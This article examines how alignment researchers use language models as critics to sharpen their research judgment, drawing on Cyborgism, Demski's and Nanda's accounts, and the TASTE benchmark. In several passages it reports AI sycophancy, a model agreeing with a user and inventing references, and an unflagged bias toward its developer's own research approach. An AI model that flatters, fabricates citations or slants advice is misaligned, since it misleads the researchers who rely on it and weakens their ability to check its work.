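# Language Models as Sparring Partners for Developing Alignment Research Judgment

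## What does it mean to use a language model as a sparring partner?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Since 2023, researchers in the field have used language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to test their own ideas. A model serves as a *sparring partner* when a researcher tests an idea by asking it for objections, counterarguments or rival predictions, but makes the decision herself. Researchers do this partly to improve their plans and papers and partly in the hope of becoming better at judging such work, though a better paper doesn't show that its author's judgment has improved.

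### A plan and the case against it

Suppose a junior researcher wants to know whether a probe that detects false statements in English also works in Polish. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing a sentence) to predict some property of the sentence, here whether it is true. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) trained such probes on sets of true and false statements. The researcher plans to train one on English statements, run it on Polish translations and report the accuracy. Before she starts, she gives the plan to an assistant and asks for the strongest reason not to run the experiment.

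A useful reply would be that she could not interpret the result either way. If accuracy falls in Polish, the language may not be the cause. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes on simple affirmative statements and found them near-perfect from the fourth layer, but between layers 4 and 10 the same probes marked true negated statements false and false ones true. This error disappeared in the middle layers. A probe that brittle could fail in Polish because of a weakness that adding the word "not" would also have exposed in English. If accuracy holds up, the probe may only be tracking how probable the text is, which sometimes correlates with truth. On one dataset in *The Geometry of Truth*, the correlation was 0.95. Probes trained on probability alone did well there, but did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth diverged.

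The reply might also mention that similar work already exists. *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024) compared probe directions across languages, and *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) scored a linear probe on translated claims separately in each language.

Each of these points is a *critique*, a stated objection to a claim, plan or draft. A reader can judge a critique for correctness, for strength and for how central its target is, and these qualities are less closely linked than one might expect. The remark about earlier papers is correct, but it is weak if neither paper fitted a probe in one language and tested it in another, and the researcher has to read them to find out. The remark about layers is central to the plan because it affects what any result would mean. She might drop the project, pick the layer in advance and add negated sentences in both languages, or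 accept the ambiguity. She makes that choice herself, and the model contributes only the objections.

### Research judgment and its slow feedback

She needs *research judgment*, which researchers often call taste, to sort good objections from bad ones. It is the ability to choose problems worth solving, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from results. In the example, the earlier papers bear on whether the problem is worth choosing. The layers and the negated sentences bear on the experiment's design, and the confusion of truth with probability bears on how to interpret a good score.

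Judgment is only part of research, and for a beginner it is the smaller part. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez gives rough weights to what he looks for in collaborators: 70% for getting ideas to work quickly and 20% for driving the direction of the project, split evenly between day-to-day choices and the larger question of what to pursue. The 70% also involves some judgment, since it includes designing a minimal experiment and predicting which ideas will work. Perez thinks most people can reach a good standard on these criteria with 6 to 18 months of trying.

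People learn research judgment from feedback, and some parts of it get much more feedback than others. Experimental design gets plenty. Perez recommends keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that a researcher can start one in the evening, look at the result in the morning and launch the next. Choosing problems gets far less, because each project takes months. Someone who finishes two projects a year has only ten results to learn from after five years, and each result depends on luck and execution as well as on the choice of problem.

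In alignment, researchers may never get even that verdict, because many of the questions concern AI systems that do not exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives two examples. Research on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, and detecting deception depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, but researchers have no known answers to check these forecasts or attributions against.

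In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith roughly ranks work by how hard it is to evaluate. The easiest kind has a clear metric, so everyone can see whether a number went up. Next is work that resembles ordinary science, where people argue over what an experiment means but can run another one. The hardest is conceptual work, such as identifying threat models or assessing a safety strategy before anyone can test it. People reach a view by thinking and arguing, and no later result settles the matter. Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating conceptual work fairly weak, though not worthless. The probe project falls in the middle of his scale, while the question of whether probes of any kind will catch a deceptive system in 2030 is much nearer the hard end.

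The usual substitute for an answer key is an experienced person. In an interview about how he selects projects, Perez described a "bottom up" style, in which he tries something, sees that it works and later figures out what problem it helps with. He added that the pure version is probably less effective for junior researchers unless they have a mentor giving feedback on their direction. But mentors are in short supply. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior people who can supervise juniors was holding safety organisations back. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of documents on hiring, reached much the same conclusion about technical research, where it found plenty of young researchers but too few senior ones to guide them.

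Mentors also disagree with one another, and researchers have since measured how much. One commenter on the published interview called Perez's method "a recipe for very mediocre projects", arguing that someone else would have done them anyway. Someone who replied guessed that the two sides differ over whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to execute them. A newcomer who learns the skill from either side also picks up that side's position in the dispute.

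A language model is appealing as a sparring partner because it is available at any hour and will review a fifth version of the same plan. But its availability doesn't guarantee good feedback, and wrong feedback that is easy to get could teach researchers the wrong lessons faster.

### Four ways to spar

The probe example shows the most common form, which is asking the model to criticise an idea. This can exercise experimental design most of all, since many objections to a plan point out a way the experiment could finish without reducing anyone's uncertainty. But the researcher practises design only if she does some of the work herself, for instance by writing her own list of objections first and then asking which ones she missed and which of the model's are wrong. If she just reads the model's list and patches the plan, she improves the plan but gets very little practice.

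Arguing the other side is a different exercise, in which the researcher assigns the model a position and has it make the best case for that position, whether or not her plan has flaws. The model might argue that truth probes are the wrong tool for catching deception in any language, because a model can output a false sentence by mistake, without deception. She then has to answer the case or concede. This mostly trains her judgment about which problems to work on, where people get attached to their choices.

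A third use is prediction. Before running an experiment, the researcher writes down a 70% chance that the probe's accuracy in Polish will be within five points of its accuracy in English. The model, without seeing her number, gives 40% and some reasons. This is the only one of the four uses where the feedback comes from an experiment's result, and it lets her check her *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. If she is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the things she rates at 70% come true, though it might take a few dozen results to begin to show this. Predicting gives her practice in designing experiments, because an experiment whose outcome everybody can foresee is probably not worth running. It also gives her practice in interpreting results, because writing a number down beforehand makes it harder to claim afterwards that she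 expected the outcome all along.

The fourth use comes late in a project, when the researcher asks the model to review a draft and check whether the evidence supports the claims. For example, a draft might claim that truth probes transfer across languages when the experiments covered only one network and one pair of languages. Reviewing gives her practice in interpreting results, provided again that she looks for overstated claims herself before the model points them out.

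Any of these uses may end with her asking the model which of two plans is better. Its answer may show *position bias*, a change in preference caused only by the order in which the items appear. She can check for this by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the model favours the Polish plan when that plan comes first and the rival plan when the rival comes first, she has learned nothing about which plan is better.

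Where no ground truth exists, researchers compare the model's choice with human verdicts, so it matters how often the humans agree. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often two judges reach the same verdict when they rate the same items independently. With two options and no ties, judges who guess at random will agree about 50% of the time. If experts agree only a little more often than that, a model that disagrees with one of them has not obviously made a mistake.

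### What preference training rewards

A language model's training affects what researchers can expect from it as a sparring partner. Developers first train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but continues text rather than answering questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers.

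Then comes preference training. People look at two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. From many such choices developers fit a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. In the standard version they fit it so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Developers then score the assistant's answers with the reward model and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers use other models instead of people to make the comparisons, and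 some skip the separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check.

A critique of a research plan can't be checked automatically. A rater comparing two critiques of the Polish project can tell in a few minutes which one is clearer and looks more thorough, but she would need to know the literature or run the experiment to tell which one is right about the layers. Training therefore rewards what raters prefer, and it rewards correctness only as far as raters can recognise it.

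This leaves room for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want, at the cost of accuracy. Sycophancy is a particular problem in a sparring partner because the researcher is using the model to get disagreement.

### Assisted performance and unassisted skill

A good sparring partner may improve a researcher's plans without improving her own judgment. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, use a distinction from educational psychology between performance and learning. Performance is what can be observed during a task, with whatever support is available, while learning is a lasting change that a person can apply to new problems on her own. Their example is a student who crams the night before a test, does well and cannot use the material later.

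For research judgment, the corresponding terms are *assisted performance*, how well a person does a task while the model is available, and the *unassisted test*, which measures their skill without it. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. In January, a researcher reads 40 research plans, each with one serious planted flaw, and tries to find the flaws. She reads 20 with the model and 20 alone, so each score is out of 20. In June, after five months of daily sparring, she repeats the exercise with 40 new plans.

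| Flaws found, out of 20 | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| With the model | 14 | 17 |
| Alone | 11 | 9 |

The bottom row suggests that sparring made her worse at this, although the top row alone would suggest that it made her better. The top row could have risen without any change in her if the developer released a stronger model in April.

The bottom row needs some care too. A drop of two plans in one person may be noise, or the June set may have been harder. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out what a proper test would require. The subject there is fact-checking, but the logic carries over. The later test must exclude the tool and anything equivalent to it, it must use new items, and it must come after a delay, so that it does not pick up a short-lived effect of the last session. It also needs a comparison, which Trattner writes as a difference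 between average delayed scores. In simplified form, with $c$ for practice with the model and $k$ for whatever the comparison group did instead,

$$\text{ETE}(c, k) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y^{\text{delay}}(c) - Y^{\text{delay}}(k)\right]$$

The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) for groups, rather than a single researcher, is the difference between their averages. If people who sparred with a model average 9 in June, and similar people who spent the same hours criticising plans without one average 12, the effect is −3. The sparring group may still have improved, for example from 8 to 9, but by less than the other group. Compared with a group that did no extra practice, the same 9 might look like a gain.

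Trattner distinguishes this from the gap between working with the tool and working without it. In June the figures are 17 with the tool and 9 without. The difference of eight measures how much the model contributes on the day. It doesn't show dependence, because a very good model would produce a wide gap even for someone whose own skill had not changed. Studies often don't measure unassisted performance. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), much of the research on AI and productivity measures performance while the AI is available.

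For much everyday work, the top row seems to matter most, because someone who wants to do sound alignment research this year is better off catching 17 flaws than 9, even if they need a model's help to do it. That argument is less convincing when the person is judging a model's output. Carlsmith describes direct human evaluation as the obvious baseline for checking automated alignment research, and a person who can find the flaw in a plan only when a model points to it is a poor check on that model.

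Both rows of the table describe one person, so neither would show another possible harm, *homogenization*, which is a drop in the variety of ideas across a group even when each member's ideas improve. If twenty junior researchers take different plans to the same assistant and all leave with versions of the same experiment, each may have a better plan than before, but the field has fewer chances to find an idea the assistant would not have suggested.

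## How have alignment researchers used models this way since 2023?

In *Cyborgism*, the first detailed account of this practice, Nicholas Kees and janus (2023) proposed that alignment researchers use base models, which have had no preference training, instead of chat assistants. janus, a pseudonymous researcher, had spent months doing this with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Their motive was partly safety. They thought that turning a language model into a reliable autonomous research assistant would also bring dangerous autonomous systems closer, so they wanted people to supply all the direction.

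### Simulated critics

A base model only continues text, so janus prompted it for criticism by starting documents in which criticism would naturally come next, such as a dialogue about an alignment idea with simulated versions of other researchers, or a draft post with a comments section for the model to fill in.

janus rarely settled for the first continuation. The routine was to generate several at once, usually a handful but sometimes a hundred or more, keep the best one, and do the same again from a point no more than a paragraph further on. To make this less laborious, janus built a tool called Loom, which stores all the branches as a tree. The largest tree came to about 10,000 pages.

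Someone choosing among so many continuations makes many small judgments about which objection is worth following. But they get no feedback on those judgments, so they never learn whether an objection they discarded was the correct one. They can also generate another objection whenever they dislike one.

Kees and janus thought that preference training made a model worse for this purpose. In their experience, ChatGPT played one limited character, tended to give the same sort of answer each time, and was reluctant to reason from unlikely premises. These limits hinder a researcher who wants the best case for a position she rejects.

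janus reported that GPT-3 had not been massively helpful for alignment research directly. janus mostly blamed the model's weakness, saying it was not quite good enough to help formalise ideas, but added that contributing to alignment research is difficult anyway. Kees and janus expected results to improve as users got better at steering models, and they proposed training alignment researchers to do this. They admitted that much of their evidence was anecdotal. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), participants in that year's AI Safety Camp and in MATS were researching the approach.

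The benefits janus did claim were indirect. Janus learned how models like GPT-3 behave by spending long hours with it, and wrote in 2020 about why models do better when they reason step by step, two years before most people recognised this. That is closer to evidence of improved judgment than most practitioners' reports, because other people later came to share the view. But janus reached it by studying the model's behaviour, with little help from the model's criticisms.

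### Were researchers short of ideas?

By March 2023, other alignment researchers were arguing that tools like these solved the wrong problem. Much theoretical alignment work is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers do not yet agree on the basic concepts or on what would count as a solution. The sceptics thought that ideas were easy to come up with in such a field, but that nearly all possible ideas violated some known constraint or failed to address the known obstacles. A machine that generated more ideas would therefore mostly give researchers more to reject.

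The sceptics thought the slow part was deciding what to define or measure. Coding an experiment may take hours or days, while working out which one would be useful can take weeks or months. A model can suggest many definitions, but that doesn't help much if they are all ad hoc. The sceptics also doubted that the tools' builders would notice this, since few of them had spent time on the hard problems themselves.

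Defenders replied that a researcher who has thought about something for a long time tends to keep going in the same direction. Unpredictable text loosely related to the problem might prompt her to change direction, even if none of it is right, and she would still make all the choices. Kees and janus made a similar point about talking to colleagues, whose ideas can help one see a connection even when one disagrees with them. One obvious worry was that someone who takes the output seriously might start to prefer ideas that sound sensible over ideas that would work.

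It was also unclear whether the models of early 2023 were unpredictable enough for this use. When asked for unique business ideas, ChatGPT generally gave existing ideas with a slight twist.

The sceptics' argument seems stronger against using models to generate ideas than against using them to criticise ideas. A standard objection can still be useful to someone who hasn't heard it. A junior researcher planning to test a truth probe in Polish may never have thought about negated sentences, and she gains a lot if the model mentions them. An experienced theorist has usually heard the standard objections, so a model that repeats them wastes her time. She needs objections specific to her own definitions, which are much harder to find in a model's training data.

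Even the sceptics thought such tools could plausibly double research productivity or, at the optimistic limit, multiply it by five or ten. They expected a limit because the person using the tool would still have to do most of the hard thinking.

### An expert's complaint

In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski, an experienced theorist who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, described his use of models. He had mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude before Claude 3, and found GPT-4 worse than Claude 2 for his purposes. He thought it was reasonable to compare technical safety research with programming because both involve turning an informal description into a formal one. When a model wrote junk code, he could keep pointing out the problems until the code worked, but with technical safety research, he wrote, "I just get garbage."

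By default Claude agreed enthusiastically with whatever he wrote and summarised his points back to him, without adding new insights or useful criticism. When it attempted structured reasoning, the reasoning was usually wrong. If he asked for papers on a niche topic, it mostly invented the references, but they were plausible enough that he often had to search for them to check whether they existed.

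Claude's answers also favoured one research programme. Whenever alignment came up, they tended to present Constitutional AI as the solution. Anthropic used this method, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, to train Claude. In one conversation Claude argued for understanding a neural network "weight by weight" over more theoretical approaches, which are the kind Demski works on. He thought this bias was an unintended result of training Claude to know some facts about itself. The bias is a different fault from flattery and may be a worse one when a researcher is choosing problems. A researcher torn between a theoretical project and an empirical one could get advice that favours the developer's own kind of work, with no sign of the bias in the answer.

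There is probably much less mathematical philosophy than code to train on, and it may also be harder, but Demski was not convinced that either explained the whole difference. He also blamed the way companies design assistants. His brother once told Microsoft's Bing that he was thinking about making a role-playing game, and it replied with a sensible list of generic advice. His brother already had a specific idea but hadn't finished explaining it, so a question would have been more useful.

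In a footnote, Demski offered a less comfortable explanation. Models help beginners more than experts, and perhaps he was a worse programmer than safety researcher. If so, the models were equally good at both kinds of work, and he judged their safety research by a higher standard.

Readers wondered how much of the trouble came from how Demski used the model. When one asked to see his prompt, he replied that he wasn't much of a prompt engineer. He would type many pages of thoughts about a topic, occasionally press enter, skim or ignore the response because it was bad, and carry on typing. Sometimes he asked for an outline or a mathematical version, but he found the results mostly boring. Another commenter had never had any success with long conversations, but said they got good use out of models by asking one question, then rephrasing it and regenerating the answer several times.

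Someone else attributed the problem to a lack of relevant training data, since alignment is a specialised field. They suggested a chatbot that looks up alignment articles before answering. At the time, the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an older model than the ones Demski was complaining about.

It's hard to tell how much of the problem came from Demski's requests and how much from the model. He asked it to organise and formalise his thoughts, so it isn't very surprising that he got summaries. But a human colleague who read pages of those thoughts would probably have objected to something without being asked.

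He proposed that safety researchers work alongside engineers and teach the models what good research conversation looks like. An expert would highlight a faulty passage, choose or write a correction, and see how that correction would change the model's other answers before accepting it. He thought a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carried far too little information for this.

### Routines from 2025

Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and has mentored about 50 junior researchers. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he hadn't used models much in his daily life until a few months earlier, but now thought that anyone trying to enter a field without them was making a mistake. He also said that models were quite bad at expert-level work and pretty good at junior-level work,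 which fits Demski's footnote.

In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Nanda suggests a routine for checking a newcomer's understanding. The learner first gives the model a review article that covers the field's main techniques, then describes a technique in her own words and asks for feedback. She attributes the description to someone else, says it seems off to her, and asks for help telling that person what they missed. The pretence is meant to counter flattery, since pleasing her now requires criticising the text. She revises and resubmits the description until she has everything right.

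Nanda told Wiblin that he often does the same with a whole paper, by typing or dictating a summary and asking the model what he got wrong. He also recommends asking the model for questions that test comprehension. He considers asking for a summary too passive, because it's hard to tell from reading one whether you have understood the paper. Writing or dictating the summary yourself is the most promising of his routines for building skill, because the learner has to commit to her own account of the paper before the model helps. The review article also gives her something to check the feedback against.

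Nanda also has a routine for getting criticism of a draft. He pastes in the text and tells the model that a friend wrote it and would be sad to get anything less than brutal honesty. He uses Google's AI Studio, which can show two responses side by side, so that he can compare a harsh prompt with a gentler one and look for points that appear only in the response to the harsh one. The criticism of one of his blog posts had sections headed "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance". An author may well want to know about such problems, but comments on tone are easier to produce than a correct objection to the argument, and a harsher prompt could just add more of them.

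For questions he cares about, Nanda recommends more effort:

1. Put the same question to all of the best current models.
2. Give all the answers to one of them, and ask it to assess their strengths and weaknesses.
3. Ask it to combine them into a single response, and repeat the process if the question is worth it.

He says this generally gives moderately better results than asking once. A simpler version uses one model, which drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, and the user reads only the final version. He saves long prompts like this as snippets he can call up with a few keystrokes, because otherwise he wouldn't bother using them.

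These last two methods are useful for getting an answer, but they are probably a poor way to learn to judge one. When three models disagree about whether an experiment is worth running, a researcher can learn the most from working through the disagreement, and merging the answers leaves that work to a model. A researcher who wanted practice could stop after the first step, decide which answer was right and why, and only then ask for the combined version. This would take longer, and saving time is much of the reason for using a model.

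To develop research taste, Nanda recommends in *My Research Process* (2025) that a junior researcher predict a mentor's answer, and the reasons for it, before asking whether to run experiment A or experiment B. If the mentor answers differently, she should find out what they knew that she didn't, and keep repeating their reasoning back in her own words until she has it right. She can also guess a paper's methods and results before reading it. Nanda lists mentors, papers, peers and the researcher's own projects as sources of feedback, but not models.

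Anyone could do the same exercise with a model in place of the mentor, but it only works if the model's answers are good. Nanda compares a mentor's answers to high-quality labels in a training set. A researcher who learns to predict a model's answers learns the model's research taste, which may be poor.

### What the accounts can support

A common reply to the sceptics is that better models and more context have solved the problem, or soon will, and there is some evidence for this. Demski found Claude 3 somewhat better than its predecessors, and Nanda thought that the value of models for newcomers had changed a lot in the six to twelve months before his interview. Nanda also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 200,000 tokens of his past writing (roughly 150,000 words) as context, and thanked it as a co-author in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). But Gemini was helping with drafting, and a model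 could imitate Nanda's style perfectly without being able to find a mistake in his argument.

The contrast between Demski in 2024 and Nanda in 2025 is also weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Demski is an expert who was describing his own conceptual work, while Nanda was mostly advising beginners in a field where they can often test their ideas by experiment. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and models are probably more useful as critics there too. So Demski and Nanda might have disagreed just as much if they had used the same model in the same week. A better comparison would have an experienced theorist try a current model, with all of her notes in its context, and count how many of the model's objections were new to her. More context should help with objections that depend on earlier papers,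 but it's less clear that it would help with choosing a definition when nobody has written down a good one yet.

There doesn't seem to be a survey of how many alignment researchers use models for criticism, as opposed to coding or literature search. The available evidence is a few accounts by people who felt strongly enough to write them. These accounts show that sparring with a model is feasible and that some experienced people like it, but they don't show how common it is, and they probably under-represent people who tried it briefly and stopped.

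These accounts also can't show that using models this way improves anyone's judgment, because none of them tested people without the model. In his guide to interpretability, Nanda wrote that he was struck by how much his MATS scholars had improved in six months, and he attributed a good part of this to better models. But he was writing about coding, and the scholars had access to the models while they worked, so he was describing how well they performed with help. A commenter on the guide preferred Gemini for learning because they had always felt they learned more slowly from Claude Opus's explanations, even though Claude seemed to ask better questions. If skill comes from answering hard questions, people could easily feel that they learn faster with the model that builds less skill.

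If a researcher's judgment improved after months of sparring with a model, the model's objections might not be the cause. *Cyborgism* describes in a footnote how its author, stuck on a school assignment, would go up to ask the teacher for help and often think of the answer just before the teacher began to speak. A researcher who writes out her plan clearly enough for a model to criticise may get some of the same benefit before she reads the reply. Measuring how much would require comparing her with people who wrote out their plans just as carefully but never sent them.

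## Can a model tell a good alignment research proposal from a weak one?

Most current models are little better than a coin toss at telling a good alignment research proposal from a weak one, judging by TASTE, a test that Baig and colleagues published in August 2026. In each question, a model must pick which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

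### A test made from opinions

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, read each proposal and infer a question that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help a company whose defences against malicious instructions did well in tests but failed in real use. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 short proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection, most of them run by the same model, cut these to three per question, or 135 in total.

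This probably makes the test harder than everyday use. Opus 4.6 had already filtered out the proposals it rated lowest, so most of the remaining differences were ones it had missed or given little weight.

Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them read each set of three and, working alone, scored every proposal from 1 to 5. A 1 meant typical language-model output, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher. Only 20 of the 1,071 scores were 5s. The researchers also marked their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong. They then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each revised their own scores.

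The authors kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and still felt strongly confident about both after the discussion. Her preference became the correct answer. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the authors limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so the test partly measures how well a model can predict that researcher's taste.

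The 77% figure for humans is an estimate, because no human took the finished test. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues took a score from one of the two researchers who had read it but discussed it in the other pair of researchers. They then checked whether these outside scores favoured the same proposal as the official answer. The two scores often came from different people, since most proposal pairs combined proposals written for different questions. With ties left out, the outside scores agreed with the official answer 77% of the time. On the 50 proposal pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depended on which surplus pairs were dropped to meet the limit on appearances. When Baig and colleagues chose these pairs at random, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

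### How much 92 pairs can show

The models saw the same scoring instructions as the researchers and had to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. Baig and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, with and without the question that had prompted the proposals, and averaged the results. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 got 58%, both behind Fable 5. Anthropic's newer Opus 5 got 51%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. All 19 models averaged about 52%.

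A model that guessed every time would be right on about half the pairs, but it wouldn't hit 50% exactly. Over 92 independent guesses, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052$$

or about 5 percentage points. Roughly 95% of guessers would land within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, which means between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is right at the top of that range and everything else is inside it. It also helps to be the best of many. If 19 models all guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them reached 60%.

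The true margin of error is probably wider, because the pairs aren't independent. Four proposals appear ten times each, and 40 of the 92 pairs contain one of them, so a model that misjudges one of these can lose up to ten pairs. Without those 40 pairs, Fable 5 got 62% on the remaining 52, but the human estimate fell to about 70%. The gap between the best model and the researchers shrank from 17 points to 8. With so few pairs, it is hard to know which gap is more accurate.

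Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the maximum amount, and from 46% to 58% on a harder version in which it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved on both versions. On the 74 pairs that combined proposals written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% when it could see the questions, well above the range expected from guessing, but only 61% when it couldn't.

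The scores also changed with the wording of the request. When the authors asked for the model's own view of which project was stronger, rather than a prediction of a researcher's score, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. A researcher who wants a sparring partner would normally ask for the model's own view, so the headline scores may not be the most relevant. But changes of this size are hard to distinguish from noise, and the ranking is a poor guide to which assistant to use.

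The newest model in the test, Opus 5, came out in late July 2026, and there don't seem to be published TASTE scores for any model released since August. Progress on other tests is not a good reason to assume that later models do better, because, as Baig and colleagues point out, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents and still scored near chance on TASTE.

### Where the verdicts went wrong

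Some of the errors came from position bias. When Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals, the probability that Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max gave to a proposal changed by 25 points on average. More than half of this might have been ordinary inconsistency, since it also changed by 16 points when they asked again in the same order. Fable 5's probabilities changed by about 4 points in either case. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score worse, even though the scores averaged results from both orders.

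A larger problem was that models gave too much weight to the question behind the proposals. The instructions, which the models also received, said that every proposal answered its question well enough and that judges should consider the quality of the idea itself. Yet when two proposals were written for the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 got only 31% of the same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points across five leading models.

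There were only 18 such pairs, so 17 points amounts to about three more correct answers per model. The direction is fairly consistent, though. With the question hidden, 16 of the 19 models did better on these pairs, two did worse and one stayed the same. The question was misleading the models, but hiding it mostly brought them up only to around 50%, which is close to guessing. Outside researchers agreed with the answers on 82% of the same pairs.

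This error matters in ordinary use because a researcher usually explains her goal before asking a model to compare two plans. The model may then favour the plan that best matches her description, even when the better plan is the one that changes the question. She could delete the description and ask again.

The authors also had five models compare the proposals on importance, tractability (how likely a small team was to finish the project) and novelty, one at a time. They then correlated these scores with the models' own verdicts and with the researchers' answers:

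| Models' separate score for | Correlation with their own verdicts | Correlation with researchers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

In their overall verdicts, the models mostly picked whichever project they considered more important, which was a poor predictor of what the researchers had preferred. Their novelty scores predicted the researchers' preferences much better but were almost unrelated to the models' own verdicts. So a model may notice that one of two plans repeats earlier work and still recommend it. Asking about novelty separately would reveal the repetition.

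This pattern doesn't show that novelty makes a proposal good. The scoring instructions told researchers to mark down ideas that a well-known paper had already covered, and the researcher who supplied 38 of the answers may like new ideas more than most people do. The pattern was also found after the fact, in the same 92 pairs.

One natural remedy is to show the model examples of good judgment. With researchers' past scores and comments included alongside the instructions, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples as shortcuts. In one case, a model predicted a researcher's score from her habit of giving 3s and her dislike of projects built on synthetic data. A researcher who fills a model's context with her own past opinions might get similar imitation.

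### What the researchers gained by talking

The researchers did not agree much with each other either. When Baig and colleagues compared all the solo preferences on proposals for the same question, two researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion.

Discussion had no effect by itself, so it can't account for all of the 15 points. Agreement after discussion was 49% across all levels of confidence, while agreement with strong confidence but no discussion was 59%. It reached 68% only when strong confidence followed a discussion, and that figure comes from about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is more than 10 points either way.

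Averaging each confident researcher's solo score with her partner's produced 57% agreement with outsiders, slightly less than the 59% for the confident researchers' scores alone. If the trouble were only random variation in how people score, averaging should have cancelled some of it out. Talking may have helped because it can correct a particular mistake. In 17% of the 129 disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct a misreading, while averaging only halves its effect on the score. Another possibility is that the discussion changed who claimed to be confident. A researcher who finds out that she misread a proposal may fix her score, but she may also stop saying that she is sure.

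Other disagreements were harder to resolve. In 23% of cases the researchers made different predictions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. One pair disagreed about a simple first experiment on whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. One researcher liked it because it was basic and nobody seemed to have done it, while the other thought it lacked novelty. Both kept their rankings after talking it over.

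When Baig and colleagues posted their results on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, one commenter called the comparison unfair because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models hadn't. One author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. But he thought that giving a model more time to reason was a better test than staging a conversation between copies of it.

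The commenter has a point. On pairs of proposals written for different questions and scored at least two points apart, confident researchers agreed with outsiders 59% of the time before discussion and 79% afterwards. The models judged different pairs, and the 59% figure compares one undiscussed score with others, so it includes noise from both sides. Still, that figure gives little reason to think a researcher working alone would have beaten Fable 5 by much.

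Another commenter thought that both the researchers and the models had too little to work with. The researchers had about ten minutes scheduled per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. A mentor who spent an hour with a proposal and looked up the earlier papers might do a lot better than 77%, and so might a model.

### Does expert approval predict good research?

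Two researchers can agree about a proposal and both be wrong, particularly if they trained in the same programmes and read the same papers. Checking whether they are right requires carrying out the proposal and seeing what results. Nobody has done this for TASTE, but researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, have done it for their own ideas.

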